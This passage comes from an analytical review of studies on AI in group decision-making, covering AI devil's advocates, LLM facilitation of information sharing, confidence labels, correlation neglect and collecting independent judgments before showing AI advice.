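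| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was meant to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe and more marginalized. Seniors often disregarded what the AI posted. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors who had sent objections through the AI saw their ideas ignored and couldn't defend them as their own without giving up their anonymity. Juniors wrote more with the AI, averaging 709 characters compared with 578 without it, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

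There is little sign that either approach changed decisions. About 80 per cent of final decisions matched the seniors' preferences, and Lee and colleagues describe decisions as largely unchanged in groups that received only counterarguments. The 2025 paper also describes the AI as influencing groups mostly indirectly, by making the atmosphere more open.

The 2026 paper seems to include the 12 groups from 2025, so the two papers probably aren't independent evidence. In both, the juniors who received only counterarguments have the same average safety rating (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15), and their ratings of the outcome match too. If the groups do overlap, the good results for counterarguments among juniors come from the same 12 people in both papers.

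These groups had no AI recommendation, and their decisions had no right answer, so nobody can tell whether the seniors should have given way. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which describes the relay's design, warns that amplifying minority opinions without checking them could introduce new biases. The higher satisfaction could also be a problem. Members were more satisfied with decisions that had mostly stayed the same, and if satisfaction goes with confidence, token opposition might make a group more confident in a mistake it was going to make anyway.

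### Getting members to share what they know

When a group shares AI advice, its members may need to pool their separate doubts to discover that the advice is wrong. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI can help people share such information in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, but they didn't give anyone a recommendation.

In their experiment, 138 groups of three chose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each member saw six facts about each candidate, two of which the others didn't have. Each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing the facts or the right answer. It summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute, and argued for an alternative if the group seemed to agree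 too quickly.

All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 per cent of groups with the AI, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to each member privately or to everyone. The experiment combined three kinds of help, so it can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025) reports a less encouraging result from a larger experiment, in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. Help from GPT-4o led members to share more information but didn't significantly improve their decisions. Córdova and colleagues credit their result to an AI that responded to specific problems in the discussion, but the newer model or a difference in the task could also explain it.

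The AI also made groups much more likely to vote unanimously, which could be dangerous if people treat agreement as a sign that they are right. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report imply these numbers of groups:

| | No AI | Private messages | Messages to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

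Of the unanimous groups, 65 per cent were right without AI and 69 per cent were right with it. Agreement became more common with AI but no less reliable, so members who grew more confident on finding that everyone agreed would have been about as justified as before. But because more groups agreed, the share of all groups that were unanimously wrong rose from 17 to 25 per cent.

The main results don't include members' confidence in their choice. Members rated how well they had performed, and these ratings didn't differ significantly between conditions, even though far more groups with AI help found the right candidate.

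### Confidence labels that fit the advice

An AI could also help people decide when to doubt it by showing how likely each answer is to be right. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested this with 184 people working alone on 20 five-option logic puzzles. After each answer, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26 per cent of the puzzles without help.

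In eight puzzles, the confidence label fitted the advice, showing high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. In seven, the label was misleading, showing low confidence for a right answer or high confidence for a wrong one. The remaining five had medium labels. Advice with fitting labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points for advice with misleading labels. People were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice if the label showed high confidence, and to reject right advice if it showed low confidence.

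Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were misleading. A simpler explanation is that they trusted advice with high labels and distrusted advice with low ones. This would help them when the label fitted the advice and hurt them when it didn't, even if they never noticed which labels were misleading.

Of these remedies, good confidence labels come closest to meeting the standard, because they lower trust mainly in wrong advice and raise it in right advice. But the fitting labels in this experiment separated right from wrong answers perfectly, which is almost the same as telling people which answers were right. No real AI could provide such labels, because even a well-calibrated one is sometimes confident and wrong. The fitting and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, always in the same order, so some of the difference in accuracy may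 come from the puzzles.

People are also bad at noticing when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26 per cent of participants who worked with an overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, and about 29 per cent of those who worked with an underconfident one recognized that it was underconfident. The overconfident AI also led to more misuse of its advice than a well-calibrated one (41 per cent against 28). *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes tests of calibrating people's confidence in themselves instead, but these also concerned individual decisions.

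Everyone in a group would see the same label, so it could help or mislead all of them at once, depending on its quality. Discussion might not reveal a bad label, since members would have little reason to disagree about it.

### Telling members where their agreement comes from

Correlation neglect suggests a simple remedy, which is to remind members that they have all read the same advice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the earlier example, three members all endorse an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. If they fully allowed for the shared source, their confidence would fall from 95 to 54 per cent when all their own evidence goes against the AI, but only from 99.5 to 93 per cent when it all supports the AI. The advice is wrong in 46 per cent of the first group of cases and 7 per cent of the second. Unlike a devil's advocate who objects to everything, the correction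 therefore lowers confidence most where the advice is most likely to be wrong.

But a reminder about the source wouldn't be enough. The three members endorse the AI in both cases, so they also need to find out what each would have thought without it. With only the reminder, the group might lose the same amount of confidence every time.

No experiment seems to have tested such a reminder on a group with a shared AI recommendation. The closest evidence comes from research described by UNSW on news articles and tweets. In one experiment, the researchers told people who had read several independent sources that those sources had used different data and methods. These people were then more convinced than people whose sources all relied on the same evidence. This shows that explaining where agreement comes from can change how much people trust it. But the researchers explained why agreement was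 strong evidence, and a group with shared AI advice would need to hear why its agreement is weak evidence.

A reminder could also backfire. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines their own evidence with an AI's. If the two overlap and the person ignores this, a more capable AI can make them less accurate. But trusting the AI too little can partly offset that mistake. Someone whose errors offset each other might do worse after a reminder that corrects only one of them or lowers their trust further.

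The right amount of discounting also depends on how much the evidence overlaps. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that treating a person's evidence and an AI's as independent does no harm if they really are independent. A committee member who examined the case before reading the advice may therefore deserve more weight than one who only read the advice.

### Keeping judgments separate

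Groups can also prevent the overlap by collecting people's judgments before they see the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. In every dataset they examined, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. They attribute the difference to people's difficulty in telling right advice from wrong.

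Separate judgments make agreement informative. Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, each person is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI agree in 56 per cent of cases, and are right in 86 per cent of those. When they disagree, the tiebreak is right only 60 per cent of the time, so anyone using the procedure would know to be less sure of those decisions.

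A simple majority vote of two people and one AI would be right in only about 74 per cent of cases overall, while always following the AI would be right in 80, because two people can outvote a much better AI. Berger and colleagues compared the vote with people who received AI advice, who may also do worse than the AI. But as AI systems improve, the vote becomes harder to justify, even if the people's separate judgments remain useful for spotting doubtful cases.

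A committee could collect members' private judgments before they see the AI's recommendation and still discuss it afterwards. Members would then know who already agreed with the AI and who changed their mind because of its advice.

The 2024 devil's advocate experiment collected most of the data needed to test this. Group members made a prediction before seeing RiskComp's and another after the discussion, and the researchers knew what each defendant had gone on to do. But the researchers didn't ask each member to estimate, as a percentage, how likely RiskComp was to be right, either after reading its prediction or after the discussion. Those two estimates would have let them check whether a remedy lowered confidence more when RiskComp was wrong than when it was right. The same team had asked for confidence after every decision in the COMPAS experiment a year earlier, but didn't do so when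 it tested a remedy.
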